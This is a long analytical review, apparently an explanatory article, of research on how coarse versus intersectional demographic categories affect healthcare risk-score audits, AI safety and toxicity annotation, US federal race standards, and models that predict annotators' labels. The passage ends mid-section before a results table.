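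| Coarse category | Visits | Finer groups | Visits by patients who gave only the coarse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 244,000 | Russian, Brazilian, Portuguese, Eastern European, other European | 92% |
| Black | 92,000 | Cape Verdean, African, Caribbean | 83% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 35,000 | Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan and seven others | 9% |
| Asian | 18,000 | Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean | 39% |

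There were 26 groups in all, including four for patients who gave only a coarse answer. The researchers examined five risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to get worse. Two were established formulas that use age and vital signs. They trained the other three on the hospital's records to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days.

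Movva and colleagues measured the trained scores' performance in four ways for each of the three outcomes, giving 12 comparisons. In each, they compared how much performance varied between the four coarse race categories with how much it varied, on average, between the finer groups within a category. The variation within categories was larger in nine of the 12, sometimes more than twice as large, so an audit by coarse race would have missed most of the variation.

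Results for small groups vary more by chance, which would produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers shrank the coarse categories to the average size of the finer groups and got the same result. This probably removes only part of the problem, because a few very large groups pull that average up to about 15,000 visits, while 17 of the 26 groups have fewer than 5,000. The significance tests are more convincing. After correction for the number of comparisons, every coarse category had, for every outcome, at least one finer group whose false positive rate differed significantly from the category's.

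Most of these measures also depend on how common the outcome is. Brazilian patients, whom the study counted as White, went into hospital less often than White patients overall, and the score missed a larger share of those who did. Some of that gap would appear even if the score worked equally well for everyone. The exception among the four measures is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. On that measure, at least one finer group differed significantly in six of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse category. So the hidden differences are real, but less widespread than they appear from the false positive rates.

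Group size had no clear relationship with how well the scores worked, except on some measures for return visits, so collecting more records on small groups might not fix the scores. A likelier explanation for the differences between groups is that the same information means different things for different patients. For example, nurses give every arriving patient an urgency rating from 1 to 5. In three of the four coarse categories, the link between this rating and what happened next differed between the finer groups.

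Even this study's table of groups covers only about 390,000 of the 418,000 visits and has no row for Native American or Pacific Islander patients. The data come from one hospital in a city with many Brazilian and Cape Verdean residents, so the specific differences it found may not hold elsewhere. Movva and colleagues also didn't cross race with gender. An audit that did so using coarse categories would group Black women born in Boston with Black women from Cape Verde, and the study gives good reason to expect some scores to work differently for the two.

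### Disagreement inside a community

Movva and colleagues studied the people being assessed. For annotators, Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs gives reason not to expect too much from finer categories. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, professional networks whose members tend to have similar education and to know what annotation is for. Twenty-one people finished the task, which covered 100 posts for each of three slurs, and seven of them also gave interviews.

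The annotators agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and treated 0.8 as high. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, when annotators judged whether posts used the b-word in a derogatory way. On whether a moderation tool should report a post containing the n-word, alpha was 0.17 when annotators imagined a Black author and −0.06 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black.

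The last figure may exaggerate the disagreement. If six annotators each report 95% of posts at random, any two of them will agree about nine times in ten, yet alpha will be around zero because chance alone explains that agreement. Something similar may have happened here, since the annotators reported posts with the n-word more often when they imagined an outsider writing them.

Annotators disagreed partly because the posts lacked context. One annotator read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A few posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and at least one used the b-word for an actual dog. The interviewees linked other differences to their upbringing and their own history with the words.

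Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard for it. The study had few annotators, but this claim is modest and the evidence supports it. A team that recruits one or two Black annotators and treats their labels as "the Black perspective" will get a different perspective depending on whom it recruits. The team is inferring a group's average view from one or two members, which is a reversed form of the ecological fallacy (inferring an individual's view from the group's average). The study doesn't show that community membership is irrelevant, because it had no annotators from outside the communities and so couldn't test whether members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

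The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how abusive a text is. For posts with the n-word, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.14 on average if the author wasn't Black, and by 0.42 if the author was. The program receives only the text, and in effect scores every post as if its author were outside the group the slur targets.

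### The US federal question on race and ethnicity

Many American researchers take their categories from the federal government. Movva and colleagues note that most US work on racial disparities in healthcare uses the Census categories. These follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) maintains to keep race data comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026).

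According to a Data Foundation fact sheet, people could choose only one race until a 1997 revision of the standard allowed several. The 1997 version still has no category for Middle Eastern or North African people, who count as White by default. Under that rule, Homan and colleagues' four raters would have joined 48 White raters instead of the "Other" group. They would have made up 8% of the combined group, and readers would have had no sign that a subgroup was missing.

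In March 2024, OMB replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with a single question that allows several answers (OMB, 2024). It added a Middle Eastern or North African category, for a total of seven minimum categories, and required agencies to collect more detailed answers within each one. An agency can ask for an exemption if the extra detail isn't worth the burden or the added privacy risk. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" rather than biological groups.

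The revision adds a missing option and makes it easier to give several answers, but analysts can still merge or drop groups afterwards. Seven categories allow 127 combinations of answers, most of them rare. An analyst who puts everyone with more than one answer into "multiracial" will lose much of the new information. Counting a respondent who selects both Black and Asian in each of those groups preserves it, although the groups then overlap. Brazilians and Cape Verdeans still have no minimum category of their own.

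The government has been slow to start using the new question. The Census Bureau (2024) at first welcomed the revision, writing that many of the changes were consistent with its own research from the previous decade. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025, OMB extended the deadline to September 2029, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026) reports that OMB also moved an earlier deadline twice, most recently to March 2027.

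In a notice dated May 11, 2026, the Census Bureau announced that the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, would use the 1997 standards after all. Neither the bureau nor OMB answered TPM's questions about the decision. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the revision, called the decision political because the bureau had tested the new question for more than a decade and was ready to use it. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB director Russell Vought, argues that finer categories create more grievances and more race-based policies. That objection applies to any classification by race, including the 1997 categories, so it is not a particular reason to count Lebanese Americans as White.

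The directive governs federal agencies, so a company or university can already add a Middle Eastern or North African option to its own annotator form. But it will find it harder to work out how many such annotators a representative pool should include, because the survey's race data will still include them under White.

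## Whether intersectional groups of annotators label differently

Of the 104 US raters who judged the "lynching tree" exchange between a user and a chatbot, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Homan and colleagues report a racial split that works out to 16 of the 23 Black raters and nine of the 25 White raters calling it unsafe. The gap is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. Women called it unsafe slightly more often than men (61% against 55%). Raters from Generation X or older did so more often than Gen Z raters (67% against 55%), although younger raters were stricter across the whole dataset.

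The panel had only 16 Black women and 7 Black men, so ratings of a single conversation show little about how Black women label. Using more conversations helps, but the ratings still come from the same 16 women, each of whom judged hundreds of conversations. If those women happened to be strict, they could produce thousands of strict ratings, and an analyst who treated every rating as independent would be far too confident that Black women as a group are strict.

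### A model of 101,286 ratings

In all 1,340 conversations in the full dataset, people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers collected ratings in three phases. In phases 1 and 2, two panels of 96 raters from the US and India judged the same 990 conversations, and 13 people served on both panels. In phase 3, the 104 US raters judged 350 new conversations, a larger share of which were seriously harmful. Raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about each conversation. A single "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe. If no answer was "unsafe", a single "unsure" made the rating unsure.

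Homan and colleagues' model treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden score for how unsafe the conversation seems to that rater. It builds up the score in steps:

1. Each conversation has its own effect, because some are worse than others.
2. Each rater has their own effect, because some people are stricter than others. This is what stops 16 strict people from counting as thousands of independent witnesses.
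3. Race, gender, age, education and phase each add a fixed amount. With only these terms, the model is additive, and it predicts a combined group by adding up its attributes.
4. Race multiplied by gender, age, education and phase gives the interaction effects. The term for East Asian women, for example, measures how far the gap between women and men among East Asian raters differs from the same gap among White raters.

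In symbols, with random noise from a standard normal distribution:

score = conversation + rater + race + gender + age + education + phase + race × (gender + age + education + phase) + noise

In this cumulative probit model, the rating is "safe" if the score is below 1.10, "unsafe" if it is above 1.35, and "unsure" in between. When a White man with a college degree rates a typical conversation in phase 1, his score is zero before noise is added, so he calls the conversation unsafe when the noise exceeds 1.35, which happens about 9% of the time.

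The model applies partial pooling to individual raters and conversations. It pulls the demographic terms only weakly towards zero, so estimates for small groups can still be extreme. It also has no term for gender combined with age, or for three attributes at once. Its prediction for young Black women adds the term for Black women to the term for young Black people, so it can't capture an effect specific to the combination of race, gender and age.

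### East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous raters

The table shows five of the interaction estimates with their 95% intervals. A value of 1 means no interaction, and a higher value means that raters judged conversations less safe than their separate attributes predict. For age, a value above 1 means that ratings become less safe with age, compared with the trend among White raters. The last column comes from a separate model of the conversations whose severity experts had rated, which were about half of the total.

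| Interaction | All conversations | Conversations with a severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.93) | 0.46 (0.22 to 0.91) |
| South Asian × woman | 1.56 (0.87 to 2.83) | 1.69 (0.94 to 3.16) |
| Black × woman | 0.75 (0.36 to 1.57) | 0.90 (0.43 to 1.83) |
| East Asian × older age | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.63) | 1.66 (1.25 to 2.21) |
| Indigenous × high school or less | 2.64 (0.65 to 15.43) | 3.12 (0.79 to 15.71) |

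(Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, which they would be in a logistic model. In a probit model the true odds ratios are further from 1. For White women compared with White men, the published figure is 1.27 and the odds ratio is about 1.6. The 2.6 for raters in the "Other" category is a figure of the same kind.)

Homan and colleagues emphasize "strong intersectional effects" for South Asian and East Asian women, but only the East Asian interval excludes 1, the value for no interaction. The model has seven such terms for race and gender, and if none of the effects were real, at least one would look as convincing as the East Asian one about 18% of the time. The East Asian result is therefore suggestive, and the South Asian result is weaker.

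The paper also puts East Asian women's likelihood of giving an "unsafe" rating 53.5% below that of White men. That figure comes from the interaction term alone (1 − 0.465), which compares two gender gaps, not East Asian women with White men. A comparison between the two groups has to add the terms for race, gender and phase as well. Doing so with the published estimates gives these rough chances of calling a typical conversation unsafe:

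| | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 23% |
| East Asian men | 7% | 34% |
| East Asian women | 2% | 17% |
| South Asian men | 13% | 67% |
| South Asian women | 34% | 87% |

East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men in both phases. They were much more lenient than White men in phase 1 but about as strict as them in phase 3, so a company that recruited East Asian women expecting lenient ratings could easily be wrong.

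The jump for South Asian raters between phases is very large, and Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour may be more sensitive to severe content. The jump could also reflect a change in where the raters lived. The first two phases recruited in India as well as the US, while everyone in phase 3 was in the US, and the model has no term for country. The South Asian raters in phase 1 were therefore probably mostly Indians, while those in phase 3 were living in America. The two groups may judge an American chatbot's jokes about race quite differently.

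The finding about Indigenous raters is the weakest. The paper describes Indigenous raters without a college education as "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so it includes a slight effect in the opposite direction. The estimate is based on ten Indigenous raters in all, divided by education. The model gives a 94% probability that the effect is positive, but with seven such terms, at least one would reach that level by chance more than half the time. The estimate is a good reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but it is too uncertain to support conclusions about them.

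Of the five results, the one for age among East Asian raters has the strongest support in the conversations with severity ratings, though it gets less attention in the paper. Older White raters gave safer ratings than younger ones, but age made almost no difference among East Asian raters. The effect is weaker in the full dataset, where the interval just includes 1.

### Did the interactions improve the predictions?

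If combined groups label differently, a model with interactions should predict ratings better than an additive one. Homan and colleagues compare their models by expected log predictive density, which adds up how much probability a model gives to each rating it has not seen. A higher score means better predictions.

| Model of all conversations | Predictive score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
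| Raters and conversations only | −56,412 | 0.588 |
| With demographics added | −47,374 | 0.604 |
| With interactions as well | −47,349 | 0.604 |

Adding interactions improved the score by a total of 25 points across tens of thousands of ratings. For the conversations with severity ratings, the improvement was only four points in the best pair of models. The paper gives no standard errors for these differences and describes the two kinds of model as having "roughly the same predictive power".

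The much larger improvement of 9,000 points from adding demographics is probably an artefact. The score is a sum over ratings, so a model fitted to fewer ratings gets a better score. Forty-four raters did not report their race, and at about 400 ratings each they account for roughly 17,700 ratings. Statistical software normally drops such people from any model that includes race, which alone would produce a gap of about this size. Adding demographics also barely changed the share of variation explained.

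The small gain from adding interactions doesn't prove that they are absent, though. The test hides one rating at a time, and the model has already learned how strict that rater is from hundreds of her other ratings, so knowing that she is an East Asian woman adds almost nothing. Hiding all of a rater's ratings and predicting them from demographics alone would be more informative, since a company deciding whom to recruit has to predict ratings this way.

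Individual differences would limit even that prediction, because raters with identical answers on the demographic form still differed with a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the model's scale, slightly more than the interaction effect for East Asian women. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also found only a weak demographic signal in chatbot safety ratings from the same source, but a much stronger one in a large toxicity dataset, especially for age. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found more evidence of demographic effects. It links polarized ratings to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined and to gender in the 990 conversations from the first two phases, while the effect of age varied between datasets.

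### Percentages and probit scores

As with log-odds, an interaction can look larger or smaller on the probit scale than in percentage points. According to Homan and colleagues, Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and 53% for an extreme one, a rise of 33 points. For White raters, the rise was 11 points. Measured in percentage points, Indigenous raters therefore seem three times as sensitive to severity.

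The model adds its effects on the probit scale, however, and then converts the total into a probability. The conversion curve is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. A shift of the same size on the probit scale therefore produces a larger change in probability for people who start nearer the middle. On this scale, moving from benign to extreme adds about 0.57 for White raters, which takes them from roughly 7% to 18%. Suppose Indigenous raters had exactly the same shift:

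| | Benign | Extreme | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White raters | 7% | 18% | 11 points |
| Indigenous raters, with the White raters' shift | 20% | 39% | 19 points |
| Indigenous raters, as estimated | 20% | 53% | 33 points |

The middle row has no interaction on the probit scale but an interaction of eight points in probability. Those eight points, over a third of the extra 22, arise because Indigenous raters were already stricter about benign conversations. The rest is an interaction on both scales.

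The right scale depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many extreme conversations its raters will flag should look at probabilities, since those determine what happens to users. A researcher who wants to know whether Indigenous raters respond differently to severity has more reason to use the probit scale, where a different starting point doesn't create a difference in response.

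### The group association index

Average strictness can miss differences between groups. Two groups could each call 30% of conversations unsafe and choose entirely different ones. In Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, the researchers therefore propose a measure of whether the members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

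The top half of this group association index (GAI) is Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of raters in the group. The bottom half is a similar measure, cross-replication reliability, for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance. For example, suppose that two raters answering at random would disagree on 50% of images, two members of a group disagree on 30%, and a member and an outsider disagree on 40%:

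- Within the group: 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.4
- With everyone else: 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2
- GAI: 0.4/0.2 = 2

A GAI of 2 can reflect a modest difference in agreement. In this example, members agree with each other on 70% of images and with outsiders on 60%. The ratio can become very large when agreement with outsiders is close to chance. It also doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others. A GAI below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another, which suggests that the group combines people with different views.

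To test whether a GAI could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the GAI each time. Each rater keeps their own answers, so the test accounts for the correlation between one person's ratings. They count only the shuffles that give a more extreme value in the observed direction, so about 10% of groups with no real association would reach the usual 5% level. Because they test many groups, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false positives to 5% of the results declared significant.

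Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GAI to the phase 3 chatbot ratings. Five of the ten combinations of race and gender had significant scores before correction, but only the score for White men, 1.26, remained significant afterwards. The nine White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The score for Black women, 1.13, was significant only before correction.

The nine Asian women had a GAI of 0.54, the lowest of the five uncorrected results, and agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. This analysis used a single Asian category, but in Homan and colleagues' estimates, South Asian and East Asian women were on opposite sides of White women. Merging them could well produce a group with no common view, although the GAI analysis did not test this.

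A much larger dataset called D3 gives better evidence that a broad group can hide a distinctive smaller one. In it, 4,309 raters from eight world regions judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Among raters from the region around China, those over 50 had a GAI of 2.23 and those aged 30 to 50 had one of 0.41, and both results held after the correction. The region as a whole had a GAI of 1.00, which on its own would suggest that the region makes no difference. The 2.23 is high partly because the older raters agreed so little with outsiders (0.06), so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

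In the same dataset, the 41 raters who chose a gender other than man or woman had a GAI of 2.17, compared with 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men. That result was no longer statistically significant after the correction, but it is a strong reason to recruit more such raters.

*Who and What?* (2026) analysed D3CODE, the published version of these data, in two halves with different annotators. The only annotator characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral value, care for vulnerable people. The analysis also found four effects of combined traits: age and socio-economic status mattered among Egyptians, and socio-economic status and the value placed on equality mattered among Chinese annotators. About 40% of the effects that remained combined a feature of the text with a characteristic of the annotator. For instance, the length of a comment affected Egyptians' labels differently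 from other annotators' labels. This helps explain why averages over many items often show so little difference between groups.

### Thirty equal groups in DIVE

Most datasets have too few people in combined groups because their creators recruited for one attribute at a time. *Whose View of Safety?* avoided this by recruiting separately for each of DIVE's 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The team removed low-quality raters, which left 637. These raters judged 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a written prompt and the image an AI model produced from it. Of the pairs, 450 concerned bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. The team gave priority to pairs that had caused the most disagreement among the person who originally submitted the image as unsafe and five trained safety raters.

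The names of the ethnic groups are somewhat misleading. The researchers recruited Middle Eastern people into the "East Asian" group and Southeast Asian people, such as Filipinos, into the "South Asian" one. The data therefore include these raters, but the labels don't identify them. Agreement among "East Asian" raters may be low only because the group includes both Koreans and Lebanese.

Raters scored each image twice, once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. When a random woman and a random man scored the same kind of image for harm to themselves, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for Gen Z compared with Gen X, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter. All three differences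 shrank when raters judged harm to others, to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502, which suggests that people disagree more about their own reactions than about how they expect others to react.

The table gives the GAI by age and ethnicity. A dagger marks results that remain significant after correction.

| | All | Black | White | Latinx | South Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (18 to 27) | 1.04 | 1.39† | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
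| Millennial (28 to 43) | 1.05 | 1.30† | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Gen X and older | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| All ages | | 1.12† | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Gen Z raters as a whole agreed with each other barely more than with everyone else, but Black Gen Z raters agreed clearly more with one another (0.33) than with people outside their group (0.24). Their agreement with outsiders was about the same as most raters' agreement with other people. Even 0.33 is low, so a single Black Gen Z rater is a poor guide to what the others think.

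The paper tests 31 combinations of two attributes. Eight are significant before correction, when chance would produce two or three. Only Black Gen Z and Black Millennial raters remain significant after it. Black raters as a whole also remain significant, so an analysis of ethnicity alone would already have found them distinctive. The combinations suggest that the pattern comes from younger Black raters. The shuffling test doesn't confirm this, because it compares Black Gen Z raters with random groups of raters, not with older Black raters. Shuffling ages among only the Black raters would test whether age matters. The gap between 1.39 for Gen Z and 1.06 for Gen X makes a real difference plausible.

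Four combinations of ethnicity and gender, all of them groups of women, were significant only before correction. Black women scored 1.12, the same as Black raters overall. No combination of gender and age was significant.

The paper says that groups defined by all three attributes are more cohesive than broader ones, but it reports GAI only for one or two attributes at a time, because members of the same three-attribute group rarely rated the same pairs. Each rater saw about 50 of the 1,000 pairs, so the 20 or so people in a group such as Black Gen Z women were just enough to cover the set once. Each group gave about 1,066 ratings across 936 different pairs, so only around 130 ratings were of a pair that someone else in the group had already rated. Thirty equal groups cover many viewpoints well, but measuring agreement within one of them would require its members to rate the same pairs. A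 team could have all the raters judge a shared subset of 50 pairs and divide up the rest.

The researchers also simulated small safety reviews to test how much the raters' demographics mattered. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then picked out the images that the first set usually flagged and the second usually passed. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that other raters passed, about 6% of the bias images. White raters passed 17 that other raters flagged. These numbers are modest but would matter to a company screening millions of images. They are also less certain than 100 repeated draws might suggest, because each image had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group, so each draw of five selected mostly the same people.

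### Bias that safety classifiers missed

*Whose View of Safety?* also compared DIVE's raters with tools companies use: two automatic image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and the majority vote of five raters trained in a written safety policy. The table shows how often all three sources gave the same answer.

| | Images | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
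| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the policy raters all missed a large share of the bias-related images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. LlavaGuard and the policy raters did better on explicit and violent images, and ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones. Bias is probably harder to detect than nudity because it can depend on noticing who is missing from an image, such as a picture of "a group of typical scientists".

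The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy raters. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, all five policy raters had originally called the image safe, and the team selected those pairs knowing this. The reference label also uses the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which makes misses more likely. Selecting pairs by the policy raters' votes disadvantaged the classifiers less directly, if at all, and they missed bias too. But the reference label combines everyone in DIVE, so this result shows the value of asking many different people without showing that any intersectional group saw bias that the rest overlooked.

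### Members and non-members of targeted groups

DIVE tests whether demographic groups judge a broad mix of images differently. Differences may be larger when annotators judge content about their own group, and Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *ModelCitizens*. They took 2,520 short statements about eight groups from Toxigen, a language-model-generated collection, and asked annotators how toxic each would be to the group it was about. Three members of that group and three non-members rated each statement. The dataset also includes 4,302 versions in which another model, GPT-4o, placed the statement in an invented Reddit discussion.

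Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts, but any two panels of three annotators will often disagree about toxicity. If each annotator independently gave a post's usual label 80% of the time, which roughly fits the agreement in this dataset, two panels drawn from the same group would differ on about 19% of posts.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because chance would produce about as many in each direction. Suvarna and colleagues found that non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts about Asian people, non-members saw less harm than members did. Disagreements were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding the invented discussion reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other groups.

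So a company can't assume that outsiders always underestimate harm to a minority. Group members' views matter at least as much for avoiding the removal of harmless posts about Black people as for catching harmful ones. Suvarna and colleagues call the two kinds of disagreement "missed harm" and "amplified harm", which assumes that members are right. That assumption is reasonable for a question about what hurts members, but members also disagreed with each other a good deal.

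The results seem to conflict with DIVE, where women and Black raters saw more harm than men and White raters, perhaps because the raters were asked different questions. The gaps in DIVE were widest when raters judged harm to themselves, and narrowed when they imagined other people's reactions. In *ModelCitizens*, men had to estimate how women would react to a post, and apparently guessed too high. Gender may also matter less than either result suggests. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between women and men in labelling tweets as sexist. Ethnicity and region did make a difference, but the content of the tweet mattered more than anything about the annotator.

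Suvarna and colleagues also trained a classifier on each set of labels and tested it against members' labels on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 72.3% on non-members' labels and 74.9% on a majority vote of both. Training on members' labels alone beat the majority vote by only two posts, so including members seems to have mattered more than excluding non-members.

The study leaves intersections to future work, and the annotators from each targeted group were demographically uneven. The published percentages for women fit a group of about 30, with 16 White women, 13 Black women, one Asian woman and no Latinas. All the Jewish annotators were White, and 90% were men. One post in the dataset tells women not to wear a hijab because it is "a symbol of oppression". The researchers categorized it as "Muslim", and two-thirds of the Muslim annotators were men. For this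 post, the study therefore counted a Muslim man as a member of the targeted group and a Christian woman as an outsider, and its design did not ensure that a Muslim woman would judge it.

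## Models that predict labels from annotators' identities

A company with no Muslim women among its annotators could train a model to predict how Muslim women would label the post about the hijab. An ordinary classifier receives only the text and predicts the label most annotators would choose. An identity-aware model also receives information about one annotator, such as an ID number or a list of attributes, and trains on each annotator's own labels, so it can predict different labels for the same post depending on the annotator. This training on real people's labels distinguishes it from a ready-made language model prompted to answer as a member of a group.

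A model that adds a fixed amount for each attribute cannot represent an interaction effect, such as the extra 15 points for Black women in the earlier hypothetical example. It can't give Black women those points without giving some of them to white women or Black men. A model that responds to combinations of attributes can represent the effect, but it will only learn it if enough Black women labelled the training data.

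### Separate outputs, juries and survey answers

In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained models with a separate output for each annotator. A shared language model processes the text, and each output uses the result to predict one person's label. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original experiments covered pools of 18 and 82 annotators. A separate output can capture anything distinctive about its annotator, including the effect of any combination of identities. But it learns only from that person's labels, and it can't predict the labels of anyone outside the pool.

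Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in the same year, adds demographic attributes to the annotator's ID. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, for example half women and a third Black, and the system combines the ratings it predicts for annotators who fit. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, the inputs pass through a "cross network", which multiplies them together and can therefore represent interactions. If a user asked for a jury of young Black women and the dataset contained only two, the verdict would depend on what the model had learned about those two.

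In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted individual annotators' ratings of comments, on a scale from 0 to 4, by putting a description of the annotator before the text. The description included demographic attributes in ordinary sentences ("The reader is a 55-64 year old white female") and the annotator's answers to a survey about online experience, such as whether toxic comments had ever targeted them. With the text alone, predictions were off by 0.88 on average. Adding either demographics or survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

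The system also has a second model that predicts which group a comment is about, so it can estimate how members of that group would rate the comment. For those members, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. Fleisig and her co-authors list better methods for intersectional groups as future work.

### A vote among nine classifiers

Lerner and colleagues studied when a moderator may fairly delete only one of two similar comments. They tried to cover intersectional groups without training a separate model for each. They added an older dataset to their own, but it mostly recorded what annotators thought the average American would say, so the models predict those guesses rather than the annotators' own opinions.

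The team trained a separate classifier on the labels from each single-attribute group: women, men, White people, Non-White people, people under 38, people aged 38 or over, Democrats, independents and Republicans. The ensemble takes a majority vote among these classifiers. This gives each group the same influence, whereas a single classifier trained on everybody's labels counts every label equally, so the groups with the most labels have the most influence.

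Lerner and colleagues compared the predictions with the majority label in each of 24 combined groups. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible labels, so that guessing scores 50%. These are six of the groups for which the ensemble did significantly better:

| Combined group | People | Single classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democratic women, 38 or over | 290 | 60.6% | 64.0% |
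| White independent women, 38 or over | 198 | 63.2% | 69.6% |
| Non-White independent men, 38 or over | 104 | 59.4% | 66.0% |
| White Democratic women under 38 | 79 | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Non-White Republican men under 38 | 10 | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| Non-White Republican women, 38 or over | 5 | 44.7% | 54.8% |

The ensemble was significantly better for nine of the 24 groups, and the single classifier for none. Six of the nine groups had more than 100 members, so the method did not mainly help small groups. For the other three, the last three in the table, the ensemble mostly improved predictions from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The ensemble scored below 55% for 11 of the 24 groups.

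"Significantly" here also means only that the improvement was consistent across 20 random splits of the same data. The result for the five older Non-White Republican women is therefore evidence about those five people, but very little evidence about other women like them.

The ensemble gives everyone the same answer, so it can't represent any difference between groups, including an interaction effect. If White men and Non-White women disagree about a pair of comments, its answer has to be wrong for one of the groups. Its better scores may have little to do with demographics, since a vote among several models usually makes fewer errors than one model does. An ensemble of nine classifiers trained on random sets of annotators would be a fairer comparison. The team's other results also suggest that the single-attribute classifiers had learned little about their own groups. The classifier trained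 on Non-White annotators scored 55.6% on Non-White annotators' labels, lower than the 58.4% scored by the one trained on White annotators.

A company could change the method to use only the classifiers for groups a person belongs to, such as women, Non-White people, people over 38 and Republicans. Different groups could then get different answers. But the vote would still fail whenever a combined group disagreed with all of the broader groups it belongs to, which is the case an intersectional method most needs to handle.

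### Socio-Contrastive Learning

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, designed a model that uses an annotator's whole profile at once. They published it in April and call the method Socio-Contrastive Learning. It works in four steps:

1. It turns the annotator's attributes into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every description that applies, such as "female", "aged 26 to 35" and "liberal". The attributes include education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality.
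2. A small neural network converts this list into a profile vector, a set of 128 numbers.
3. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converts the text into another set of numbers.
4. Further layers combine the two sets and predict whether this annotator would call the text hateful or toxic.

The small network in step 2 can represent an interaction. One of its units could compute

max(0, Black + woman − 1)

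which is 1 for Black women and 0 for everybody else. Later layers can then raise or lower the prediction for Black women alone, by as much as the data call for. The layers in step 4 could do the same without a profile vector, so this ability doesn't depend on the contrastive part of the method.

The contrastive part is a second training goal. Besides predicting labels correctly, the model should give similar vectors to annotators who agree and different vectors to those who don't. Training proceeds in batches of 32 labels. For two annotators i and j in a batch, let s(i, j) be the similarity of their vectors, and let

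p(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

where k runs over everyone in the batch. This is j's share of i's total similarity. The penalty is then

average of −log p(i, j) over pairs who gave the same text the same label
\+ average of p(i, j) over pairs who gave the same text different labels

If two annotators agree about a text, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the pair's penalty from 2.3 to 0.7. If they disagree, the same change raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5. Pairs who labelled different texts don't count. Each annotator's vector comes entirely from their attributes, so two annotators with identical profiles have the same vector, however often they disagree.

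Zhang and Çöltekin tested the method on a hate speech dataset and a toxicity dataset. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's flags that matched the annotator's) with recall (the share of the annotator's flags that the model reproduced).

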